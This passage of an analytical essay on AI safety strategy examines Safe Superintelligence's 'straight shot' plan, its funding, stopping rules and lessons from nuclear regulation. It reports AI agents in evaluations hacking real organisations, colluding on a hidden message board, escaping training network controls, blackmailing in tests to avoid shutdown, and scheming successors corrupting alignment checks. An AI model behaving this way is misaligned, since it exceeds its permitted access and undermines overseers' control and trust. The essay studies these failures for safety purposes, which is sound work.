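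Sutskever's former colleague Jan Leike told 80,000 Hours that alignment had become a problem researchers could iterate on and would probably solve. One of his reasons was that checking work is easier than doing it, including in alignment research. If checking is no longer easier once systems are much smarter than whoever checks their work, researchers can't iterate this way.

The best-known gradualist is probably Christiano. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, although he speaks for himself on these questions. He used to define a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Under that definition, people would live through several years of obvious upheaval before the fastest change. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls the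 definition arbitrary and warns that people tacitly attach other assumptions to it, such as that a slow takeoff means the world will recognize the danger or that alignment will be easier.

Christiano now thinks there may be very little time. When he first appeared on Patel's podcast, he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In the lectures in Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the eventual chance of a takeover at about even if developers were to build AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stresses that these figures are his own judgement and don't come from a model.

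He has changed his mind mainly about the speed of AI progress. He told an audience in Toronto that AI had achieved more in mathematics during October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if research on AI itself sped up in the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He still believes that small failures come before large ones, but he worries that developers may not have good enough governance to notice when things start going wrong, or to respond. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms now.

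Before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse memo went unheeded for thirteen months, during which reactor designs hardly changed. Zvi's (2026) summary of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists the possibility of ten years' AI progress in a single year. At that rate, a thirteen-month delay would cover almost eleven years of progress at the ordinary pace, and the warning might describe a kind of system that no longer existed.

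Not everyone accepts the urgency. In *AI #194*, Zvi agrees that there is a real risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much in response to one report on the pace of AI research. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term path to human extinction, though he worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If they are right, there may be years to learn from incidents like those of 2026.

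### What happened in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than steal the answers.

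Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI's staff had not known the state of the system they were running.

Christiano considers this incident close to a rehearsal for a takeover. In his lectures, he said that the agents had ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation, and mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of people as obstacles. He also warned that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, which can make the next failure harder to see. Zvi is less sure that a similar incident with a much stronger model would grow into a disaster. The model might get its reward and stop trying to keep control, or people might notice before the damage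 became permanent. He thinks many people's views of the danger depend on this question.

Anthropic found the same kind of failure in its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Millar (2026) writes in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Google then reported that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. If his dates are right, three developers had similar accidents within about four months, the first well before the attack on Hugging Face.

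The companies did make changes. OpenAI paused some of its training, began asking for safety cases before large training runs and let outside evaluators work inside the company, while Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations for several weeks. METR and Redwood Research also published reports on the Hugging Face attack alongside OpenAI's. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira also lists a forensic report that Palisade Research co-wrote and Senate testimony by METR's Chris Painter.

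Learning from AI accidents has had mixed results so far. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past the controls meant to keep it off the open internet during training, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and reported the incident within days, so it had apparently become better at catching such failures. But the corrections it had made since July did not prevent another one.

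These incidents are good evidence for the gradualists' claim that small failures come first and teach something useful. They are weaker evidence that developers will recognise the most dangerous failures, because developers can learn only from the agents that someone caught.

### Whether AI developers can learn as reactor operators did

American reactor owners must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and send a written report within 60 days of many lesser events, including some that hurt nobody. Reports of minor events matter most for learning, because there are enough of them to reveal a pattern before a core melts.

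AI developers have some reporting duties, but these focus more on harm. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. The category for loss of control over a model includes only cases that cause death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to provoke deception. An AI equivalent of Davis-Besse might therefore go unreported, although the European Union also requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models on its market.

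The public has learned about most of the 2026 incidents from the companies involved or the victims, who chose when to disclose them. Zvi wrote in a newsletter on 19 November that people had finally learned the extent of an incident on 19 July. Four months is a long time for other developers to wait for these details if they have the same weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is AI's closest equivalent to INPO. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't send teams from one laboratory to grade another. AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than electricity companies had, since an account of how a model failed may reveal how it was trained. They also compete for the same customers, whereas most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies. Even so, AI developers may increasingly be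 affected by one another's accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, federal investigators and senators began paying attention to the industry, and the next accident at one company could lead to rules for all of them.

At a White House meeting in September, the largest AI developers promised to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors, though the agreement has no legal force. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also started as a voluntary arrangement, but it was backed by an insurer that could charge badly run plants more and a regulator that could shut them down.

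By the end of May 1979, the NRC had ordered the owners of the other operating reactors of the same make to keep them shut until they had made the first corrections. European regulators can demand changes to powerful AI models on their market, but they may have no authority over a model that a company only uses internally. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to fix and when to resume. If their investigators had found a dangerous fault shared by every laboratory, they could have published it, but no American regulator had clear authority to make the other laboratories stop until they had fixed it.

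## What a straight shot requires, and SSI's record

A company taking the straight shot has to go for years without revenue from customers or their reports of problems, and then decide whether its one system is safe enough to release. SSI has been working on this plan since June 2024. It has raised plenty of money but published almost nothing about how it would test its system or when it would stop.

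### What the plan needs

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Years of funding without revenue | The company has to sell a weaker system, or sell itself |
| Enough computing power for research | It can't find out whether its ideas work at the scale that matters |
| Staff who stay | Knowledge of the system, and of how it might fail, leaves with them, perhaps to a less careful rival |
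| Security against theft | Somebody else gets the system and can run it without any of the safeguards |
| Ways to test without users | The first realistic test is the release of a superintelligence |
| A written rule for when to stop | The company decides what is too dangerous after years of work, when stopping costs it most |
| An outsider who can enforce the rule | The people who want to continue can rewrite it |
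| A plan for the first release | Nobody has settled who gets the system first, or how to take it back |

A company with money, computing power, staff and security might well build a superintelligence, but those four things would not make the superintelligence safe. The stopping rule is especially important for SSI, because its promise to keep safety ahead commits it to nothing unless it has decided in advance what it would do if safety fell behind.

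### Yudkowsky's checklist

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, set out what he would want from any organisation building AGI. He wrote the list in 2017, seven years before SSI existed, so he didn't design it to flatter or embarrass the company. His six dimensions are:

- *Trustworthy command*: the people with legal and practical control of the project, including any AGI it runs, deserve that trust.
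- *Research closure*: the project can keep its discoveries to itself.
- *Strong opsec* (operational security): it can protect them from spies and thieves.
- *Common good commitment*: its leaders and staff are credibly working for everyone's benefit.
- *Alignment mindset*: someone with real authority over technical decisions understands deeply how an AI system could go wrong, and can invent new ways to prevent it.
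- *Requisite resource levels*: it has the money, people and computing power to compete with the leading projects.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, his colleague Rob Bensinger quotes a 2017 strategy summary from their institute that adds a few requirements. A project should give alignment work heavy priority and have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers should also be able to explain which problem each part of their system is working on. The institute did not believe that any project at the time met all its conditions.

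These lists overlap with the requirements in the table on resources and security, but nobody outside the company enforces them. They rely on the character and judgement of the people in charge, which is their biggest difference from nuclear regulation. Keeping research closed also makes outside checks harder, because a company that shares nothing can't easily prove its claims. Nuclear regulators handle this by letting inspectors see documents that the public can't, and an AI developer could make a similar arrangement with outside testers.

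The institute's 2017 summary also recommends building an AGI with only the capabilities it needs for a limited job, because each extra capability makes alignment harder. SSI, by contrast, is aiming for superintelligence. Sutskever did tell Patel it would be "materially helpful" to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how.

### The money

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion in the spring of 2025 in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, put the new valuation at $30 billion, when the company had about 20 employees. Later reports give $32 billion.

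The largest investment came from the chip maker Nvidia on 27 July 2026. SSI and Nvidia's joint announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), calls it "substantial" without giving an amount. Press reports put it at about $5 billion, which would bring the total to $8 billion.

That is a lot for a company with no product to sell, though many of its peers have none either. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent AI research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

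Whether $8 billion is enough depends on how long the work takes. In November 2025 Sutskever said he expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in five to twenty years. If SSI had not yet spent any of the $8 billion, it could spend $1.6 billion a year for five years, or $400 million a year for twenty. SSI has not announced a source of revenue. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

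### Whether $3 billion goes further without products

Before the Nvidia deal, SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its main rivals. Sutskever argued to Patel that the gap in research funding was much smaller than it looked. Rivals spend much of their money on *inference*, the computing needed to run finished models for customers, and they also pay engineers, salespeople and some researchers to work on products, while SSI has none of these costs.

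Sutskever added that new ideas rarely need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, used two graphics processors. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64 processors, which he estimates would equal about two of today's.

Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. That figure excludes inference, so SSI's savings from not serving customers don't narrow the gap. Sutskever answered that rivals divide their computing among many projects and kinds of data. That could close much of the gap. If SSI spent its $3 billion over three years, a rival spending $5.5 billion a year would have to divide it among five or six equal projects before SSI could match it on one. Such a split is quite possible for a company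 working on text, images, video, speech and coding agents.

But this argument is about discovering ideas, which is only part of the plan. Sutskever accepted that more computing power helps build the best possible system, particularly when everyone uses the same approach. He also agreed with Patel that researchers widely adopted the transformer after it had worked at increasingly large scales.

By July 2026 he thought SSI was ready for larger experiments, saying in the SSI and NVIDIA announcement that it had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, which the companies say will increase its computing power about tenfold. They did not say how much it had before. SSI now needs big computers, as its rivals do. It also needs to repeat its safety tests as the system grows, using chips it could otherwise use for training.

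### People and secrets

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, but Sutskever refused. That summer his co-founder Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive, left to join Meta, and Sutskever took over the role. When Patel suggested that people were unlikely to leave a company making many breakthroughs, Sutskever answered that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta and gained "a lot of near-term liquidity". He said nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

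Gross's departure is little evidence about SSI's research, since a large and immediate payment is enough to explain it. It does expose a problem with the plan, which is that SSI asks its staff to wait for their money while rivals offer it now, because shares in a private company without revenue can be hard to sell. SSI has still grown, to more than 50 employees by August 2026, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

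SSI's refusal to sell counts in its favour under "trustworthy command" on Yudkowsky's checklist, because Sutskever had the authority to turn down one of the world's richest companies and used it. But the plan depends heavily on him. According to reporting summarised by JNS, he was the main reason investors put in the $2 billion. SSI hasn't explained who would decide what to do with a dangerous system if he left, or who could overrule him if he stayed and made the wrong decision.

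SSI does well at keeping its research secret. JNS reports that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering its offices. The company also discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn. These measures help stop ideas from leaking and make staff harder for recruiters to find, but it is hard to tell from them whether SSI could stop a government's hackers from copying a trained model. SSI's security also depends on other companies. In 2025 Google Cloud agreed to supply it with chips for its research, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is both an investor in SSI and a competitor.

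### Testing without users

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. If 50 employees each have 20 conversations a day with it, they will wait nearly three years, on average, to see this happen once. A chatbot that handles ten million conversations a day would do it about ten times a day. SSI could use other AI systems to act as users and run a million conversations quickly, but these would cover only situations that somebody had thought to simulate.

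Engineers sometimes build things that must work without a long trial in ordinary use. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist who spent six years at an engineering research firm, mentions guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and electronics that had to operate inside the sun's corona. Engineers on such projects can estimate the heat, vibration and radiation in advance and reproduce much of it on the ground. The conditions a superintelligence will face are much harder to list, because they include people, institutions and other AI systems that react to what it does.

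Even without customers, SSI could have outside evaluators test its systems before it releases anything, as OpenAI has done, but it hasn't announced any such arrangement. Nvidia did get "rare access" to SSI's research, according to the SSI and NVIDIA announcement, but it was deciding whether to invest.

Testing would be harder still for the kind of system Sutskever has in mind, which would learn each job after its release. A test before release would miss whatever the system learned later. Patel suggested that many copies could learn different jobs and pool their knowledge. The combined system might become far more capable without another training run, so the company would have no obvious moment to test it again. Any stopping rule would have to cover what the system learns in use as well as in the laboratory.

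### A rule for stopping, and someone to enforce it

SSI has no known published safety framework, safety test result or stopping rule. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that the company had not released any notable models or research papers. A month later, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) described its website as little more than a short mission statement and a recruitment link. SSI may well have private rules, but outsiders can't tell whether it follows them or whether it has changed them.

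A useful rule would be specific enough to make SSI do something it didn't want to do. It might require SSI to stop training if its monitors missed more than one in a hundred deliberately planted sabotage attempts, and to resume only after an outside evaluator had confirmed that the problem was fixed. SSI could publish such a rule without revealing how its system works.

Larger developers publish more, including OpenAI's risk framework, system cards and training guidelines. OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, despite the harm to its competitive position, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4*. It has since proposed limits on capability for all developers, to stay in place until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's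 *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*.

Publishing a framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to, but it doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI had published one, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. A secretive company could also be more careful than one that publishes more. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. The attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack, Asianet Newsable reports. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead is also public, but it is so general that a court would struggle to decide whether the company had broken it.

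A straight shot can also fall outside rules written for companies with products. The California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models in internal use, but only if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A company with no revenue is exempt from both duties, however much computing power it has, even though most of a straight shot's risk before release comes from internal use.

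Small companies can be more open than this. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in February 2025, had raised $2 billion by that July. In November 2026 it released a model called Inkling 2 Small and listed the model's weaknesses, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company said it would let anyone download the full model only after outside safety tests. The comparison is a little unfair on test results, because SSI has no product to test, but SSI could still publish its rules for tests and for stopping.

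### The model that investors said was coming

SSI's plan for a first release is no clearer. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe". The July 2026 announcement still calls SSI a "straight-shot" laboratory. Sutskever expects to release any superintelligence gradually, but he hasn't said who would get it first, how many copies SSI would run, or what would make the company withdraw it.

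In August 2026 several people suggested that SSI's first model was close. Early that month Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release a model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year, but didn't name its maker. According to 机器之心, the commentator Andrew Curran then passed on a rumour, which he said he couldn't verify, that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough in *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning after training ends. The next day Globes reported that Baker expected a launch by early the following week.

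No confirmed release seems to have followed. Singh's survey in late October mentions a product from Thinking Machines but none from SSI, and no firm report of one had appeared by the start of December. The August claims came largely from people whose firms own part of SSI and would gain if it looked close to success. The claims are poor evidence that SSI has a finished model, and even poorer evidence about whether such a model is safe. Releasing anything short of superintelligence would also have meant giving up the straight shot.

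### Investors are a commercial pressure too

SSI promised in its founding statement that its business model would keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The promise has some substance, since SSI has no customers threatening to leave and no sales targets to meet. Anthropic, by contrast, went public on 19 November 2026, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, so its managers can now see investors' opinion of them change daily.

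But SSI's investors expect a return, and the longer they wait, the more the company must be worth to provide it. Suppose they want 20% a year on the $32 billion valuation. SSI would have to be worth about $80 billion after five years and about $1.2 trillion after twenty, the two ends of Sutskever's forecast, and more if it sold new shares in the meantime. Venture capital funds usually plan to return money to their backers within about ten years. A superintelligence that took fifteen years would be too late for many of them, even if the research had gone well.

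Globes reported in August that some of SSI's investors were estimated to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The newspaper named no source, so the report is weak evidence of what is happening inside the company, but investors have an incentive to press for a product whether or not it is accurate. Besides owning shares in SSI, Nvidia has an interest in selling it chips. According to Globes, SSI will probably repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors, and Nvidia would sell fewer of them if SSI stopped training for a year.

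A company with revenue can sometimes refuse its investors' terms and fund itself. SSI has no revenue, so it has to go back to its investors whenever it runs short. It will need the most money when it is building its largest systems, and investors will want to see what those systems can do. If a safety test has just gone badly, Sutskever will have to explain why he wants to stop while asking them for billions of dollars.

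## Whether safety can be solved before capabilities

SSI's promise to keep safety ahead amounts to a rule that a developer never builds a system more capable than it has already shown would be safe. Advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" then means advancing them as fast as the developer can show that more capable systems would be safe.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses nearly the same picture in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calling C the "capability frontier" and S the "safety range". He compares AI developers to explorers in a dark cave containing slime that gives off poison gas if anything touches it. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime safely, but only a weak torch for finding it, and they have to stand still until the way ahead is clear. Similarly, a developer needs ways to make stronger systems safe, ways to judge how dangerous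 a system would be, and the restraint to stop.

### How long the developer waits

Suppose C and S both start at 1, and that a developer could double C every four months but needs twelve months to double S. (Both speeds are invented.)

| After | C without the rule | S, and therefore C under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 64 | 4 |
| 3 years | 512 | 8 |

The developer could have reached 8 after one year, but the rule makes it wait until the end of the third. Capability research that could be done in *t* months takes 3*t* months, so the developer spends two-thirds of its time waiting. A head start on safety helps for a while. If S began at 4, the developer could advance capabilities at full speed for a year, until C and S were both 8, and would then slow to the pace of S.

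The developer could also obey the rule without waiting, by moving researchers and chips from capabilities to safety until, say, C and S both doubled every six months. It would then reach 8 in eighteen months instead of three years. But this works only if safety research speeds up when more people do it.

Real capabilities don't fit on a single scale. A developer might have good evidence that its system is safe for writing software and none that it is safe for running a laboratory. Carlsmith accepts that his model simplifies this, and that "safe" is a matter of degree. He thinks the model still works for whatever standard a developer sets, such as a given probability of failure.

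### Knowing S before C gets there

The rule is consistent, and a developer willing to wait can follow it. But S is a claim about systems nobody has built yet. If C is 4 and S is 8, the developer is vouching for the safety of a system twice as capable as any it has tested. A safety case could set out the argument, but its evidence would come from weaker systems. Fermi could predict how a bigger pile would behave because he had a theory connecting it to the smaller ones.

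A developer that overestimates S can follow the rule exactly and still build something dangerous. S can also fall. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company learned that it could not safely run systems it was already running. C then exceeded S, even though nobody had just trained a stronger model. The rule therefore has to cover both when to build new systems and what to do with existing ones if the evidence that they are safe no longer holds.

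Many researchers hope to raise S one generation of AI at a time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan. AI agents of one generation work with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which help to assess their successors. Even if each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. One mistake could let a scheming system help with all the later assessments.

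### The case for putting safety first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, in a 2002 paper on risks to human survival. He reasoned that people will probably invent most useful technologies eventually, so a permanent ban is unlikely to hold, but they can still influence which come first. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many countries had those weapons. For AI, the same idea supports both spending more on safety and slowing capabilities. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* applies it to the labour of AI systems, which he wants developers to direct towards safety research, risk evaluation and restraint.

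Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argue that alignment is hard to add later. Yudkowsky has compared it to computer security, where engineers usually have to redesign a badly designed system because patches rarely make it secure. A capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to resist correction, because it would achieve less of its current goals if somebody changed them. Soares argued in 2022 that some alignment research has to happen in sequence because each idea builds on the last. Hiring more people would not make up for the lost years, so the developer in the example could not simply buy faster growth in S.

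Current models provide some evidence against this. Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that simple interventions late in development have worked very well. In tests, earlier models often blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. After a modest amount of extra training material, the rate of blackmail fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. MIRI's argument is mainly about systems whose output developers can no longer read and understand.

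MIRI's leaders have since become more pessimistic. In a January 2024 strategy update that Carlsmith quotes, Soares and Yudkowsky said that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. On that view, S will stay well below superintelligence for a long time, however much companies spend on it.

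The best-known public demand for putting safety first is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the early signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. In the organisers' own poll, reported in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported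 the status quo.

The statement applies the rule at a single threshold, so developers could keep raising capabilities until they were close to superintelligence. SSI would not judge the safety of its own system, and its confidence in that system would count for little. Public support is a separate condition, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. They might never reach one, in which case the conditional prohibition would become permanent.

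### Safety research needs capable models

Anthropic made this objection central to its *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. It argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only with large models. Debate between two AI systems, for example, requires both to argue well enough for the judge to learn something. Anthropic concluded that a company concerned about safety had to work with models near the frontier.

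Leike's more recent account gives capable models a bigger role. He thinks people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, and that this model can then work out how to align a superintelligence. During 2025, Claude took over writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and reading most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll that Leike mentions, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

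The objection is a good reason not to expect a complete solution on paper before anyone builds a capable model. It is weaker against the rule, which lets a developer study any model up to S, and nobody can fully explain the behaviour of many existing models. The objection could also justify any advance, because there may always be a failure that appears only in the next model. A developer could guard against this by naming the experiment that needs a stronger model before training that model, and by using it for nothing else until the experiment is done.

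### Safety methods can raise capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same kind of training helped make ChatGPT useful to ordinary people, and ChatGPT's success drew heavy investment in stronger models. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* counts safety itself as a capability, since following people's intentions makes a system more useful.

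This does little harm if the developer obeys the rule. Suppose a new method would let it double C twice but supports only one doubling of S. The developer would double C once and stop. The harm comes from a competitor that copies the method and uses both doublings. That is a reason to keep some safety methods secret, as Yudkowsky's checklist recommends, although a secret method can't make other companies' systems safer. If Soares is right that some research has to happen in sequence, a method that brings superintelligence a year closer also removes a year of that research. Researchers should therefore judge a method by how the least careful developer likely to get it would use it.

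### Nobody agrees on what "solved" means

Leike's team measures alignment mainly by *automated auditing*. One AI agent puts a model into situations that might lead it to misbehave, and another judges what the model did. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Leike calls the method very imperfect, but the best available. He still describes aligning systems that people can't understand as an unsolved problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, does too, although its author thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. Evidently, even the people who produce good scores for today's models can't use those scores to tell how far up S extends.

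Researchers also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites Greenblatt's view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Some people would consider that a triumph, but it is far more risk than a regulator applying the American benchmark for reactor core damage would accept.

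Sutskever and Barak disagree about what an aligned system would do. Sutskever told Patel that companies should aim for AI that cares about sentient life, including AI systems if they are sentient. Patel replied that people might then be a tiny minority of the beings it cared about. Barak wants AI to follow detailed specifications, and to do what an ordinary person would find reasonable when the specifications are unclear. A superintelligence that overruled a lawful instruction in order to protect animals might count as aligned by Sutskever's standard but not by Barak's.

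A developer can still apply the rule without a final definition, but it needs a test for the next step, with a pass mark set before training begins. Nuclear engineers never "solved" reactor safety either, and regulators licensed plants against limits they had chosen. However, a company that sets its own pass mark can make S as high as it likes.

### The argument that safety work makes failure worse

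Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a stranger objection, which they offer as a puzzle. A rock climber is certain to fall at some point. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so the kind thing to do is refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk:

- An AI system will fail at some point. (They suggest counting a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
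- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. They don't think the argument obviously carries over to nuclear safety. One reason is that a reactor doesn't grow more powerful the longer it runs without an accident.

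Cappelen and colleagues argue, against optimists who deny that failure is certain, that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. They give three reasons to doubt that it can. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices. Second, safety requires precision, while a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Third, even if AI improves protection as quickly as it increases danger, a temporary lag in protection could be disastrous.

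Cappelen and colleagues consider two other replies. Developers could try to limit the damage instead of preventing failure, but this relies on the same fallible people, and undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. Developers could also learn from the first failure. They answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every later one too.

That last answer is the weakest part of the argument, because an AI developer keeps its models and knowledge after an accident, unlike a climber who falls and has to start again from the ground. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, but it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. An early failure therefore doesn't necessarily keep C low.

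Whether safety work reduces expected deaths can depend on whether an early disaster would end AI development. As a rough example, suppose AI will soon cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people unless safety work prevents it, and that a later disaster might kill all 8 billion of us if development continues. If the early disaster ended development for good, the safety work would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later disaster were below one in 800,000 (10,000 ÷ 8 billion). But if development resumed and the later risk stayed the same, refusing the safety work would add 10,000 deaths without preventing any.

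The argument also depends on safety work letting capability rise, but under the rule C can rise only as far as S does. The argument applies much better to work that reassures people without making the system safe. A developer that advances as fast as possible is exposed to the danger of false reassurance, because it uses every gain in S to raise C and leaves no margin. If it has overestimated S, it will discover the mistake with the most powerful system it has ever built. It could reduce the danger by, for example, keeping C at no more than half of S.

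### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Sutskever had tried to speed up safety research once before, at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team under him and Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date. Leike explained in AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview, that the team meant to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. It would first build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

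In December 2023 the team published an experiment on weak-to-strong training, in which they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. With the team's best method, GPT-4 performed language tasks at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That was much better than the weaker model but below GPT-4's full ability, so people supervising a superintelligence this way might get only part of what they wanted.

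Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20%.

Ten months of work can't show whether the team would have succeeded in the full four years, which would have ended in July 2027. The episode is better evidence about budgets, because the team had no way to claim its promised share of chips when others at OpenAI wanted them. SSI has no product teams competing for chips, but its capability researchers still need them.

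### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Three years after OpenAI announced its plan, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited version of it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking, to reduce in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, shared results and tried again. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model to produce training data.

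The agents tried to raise scores on three to five public tests for each fault, without seeing the questions. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on just one test. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

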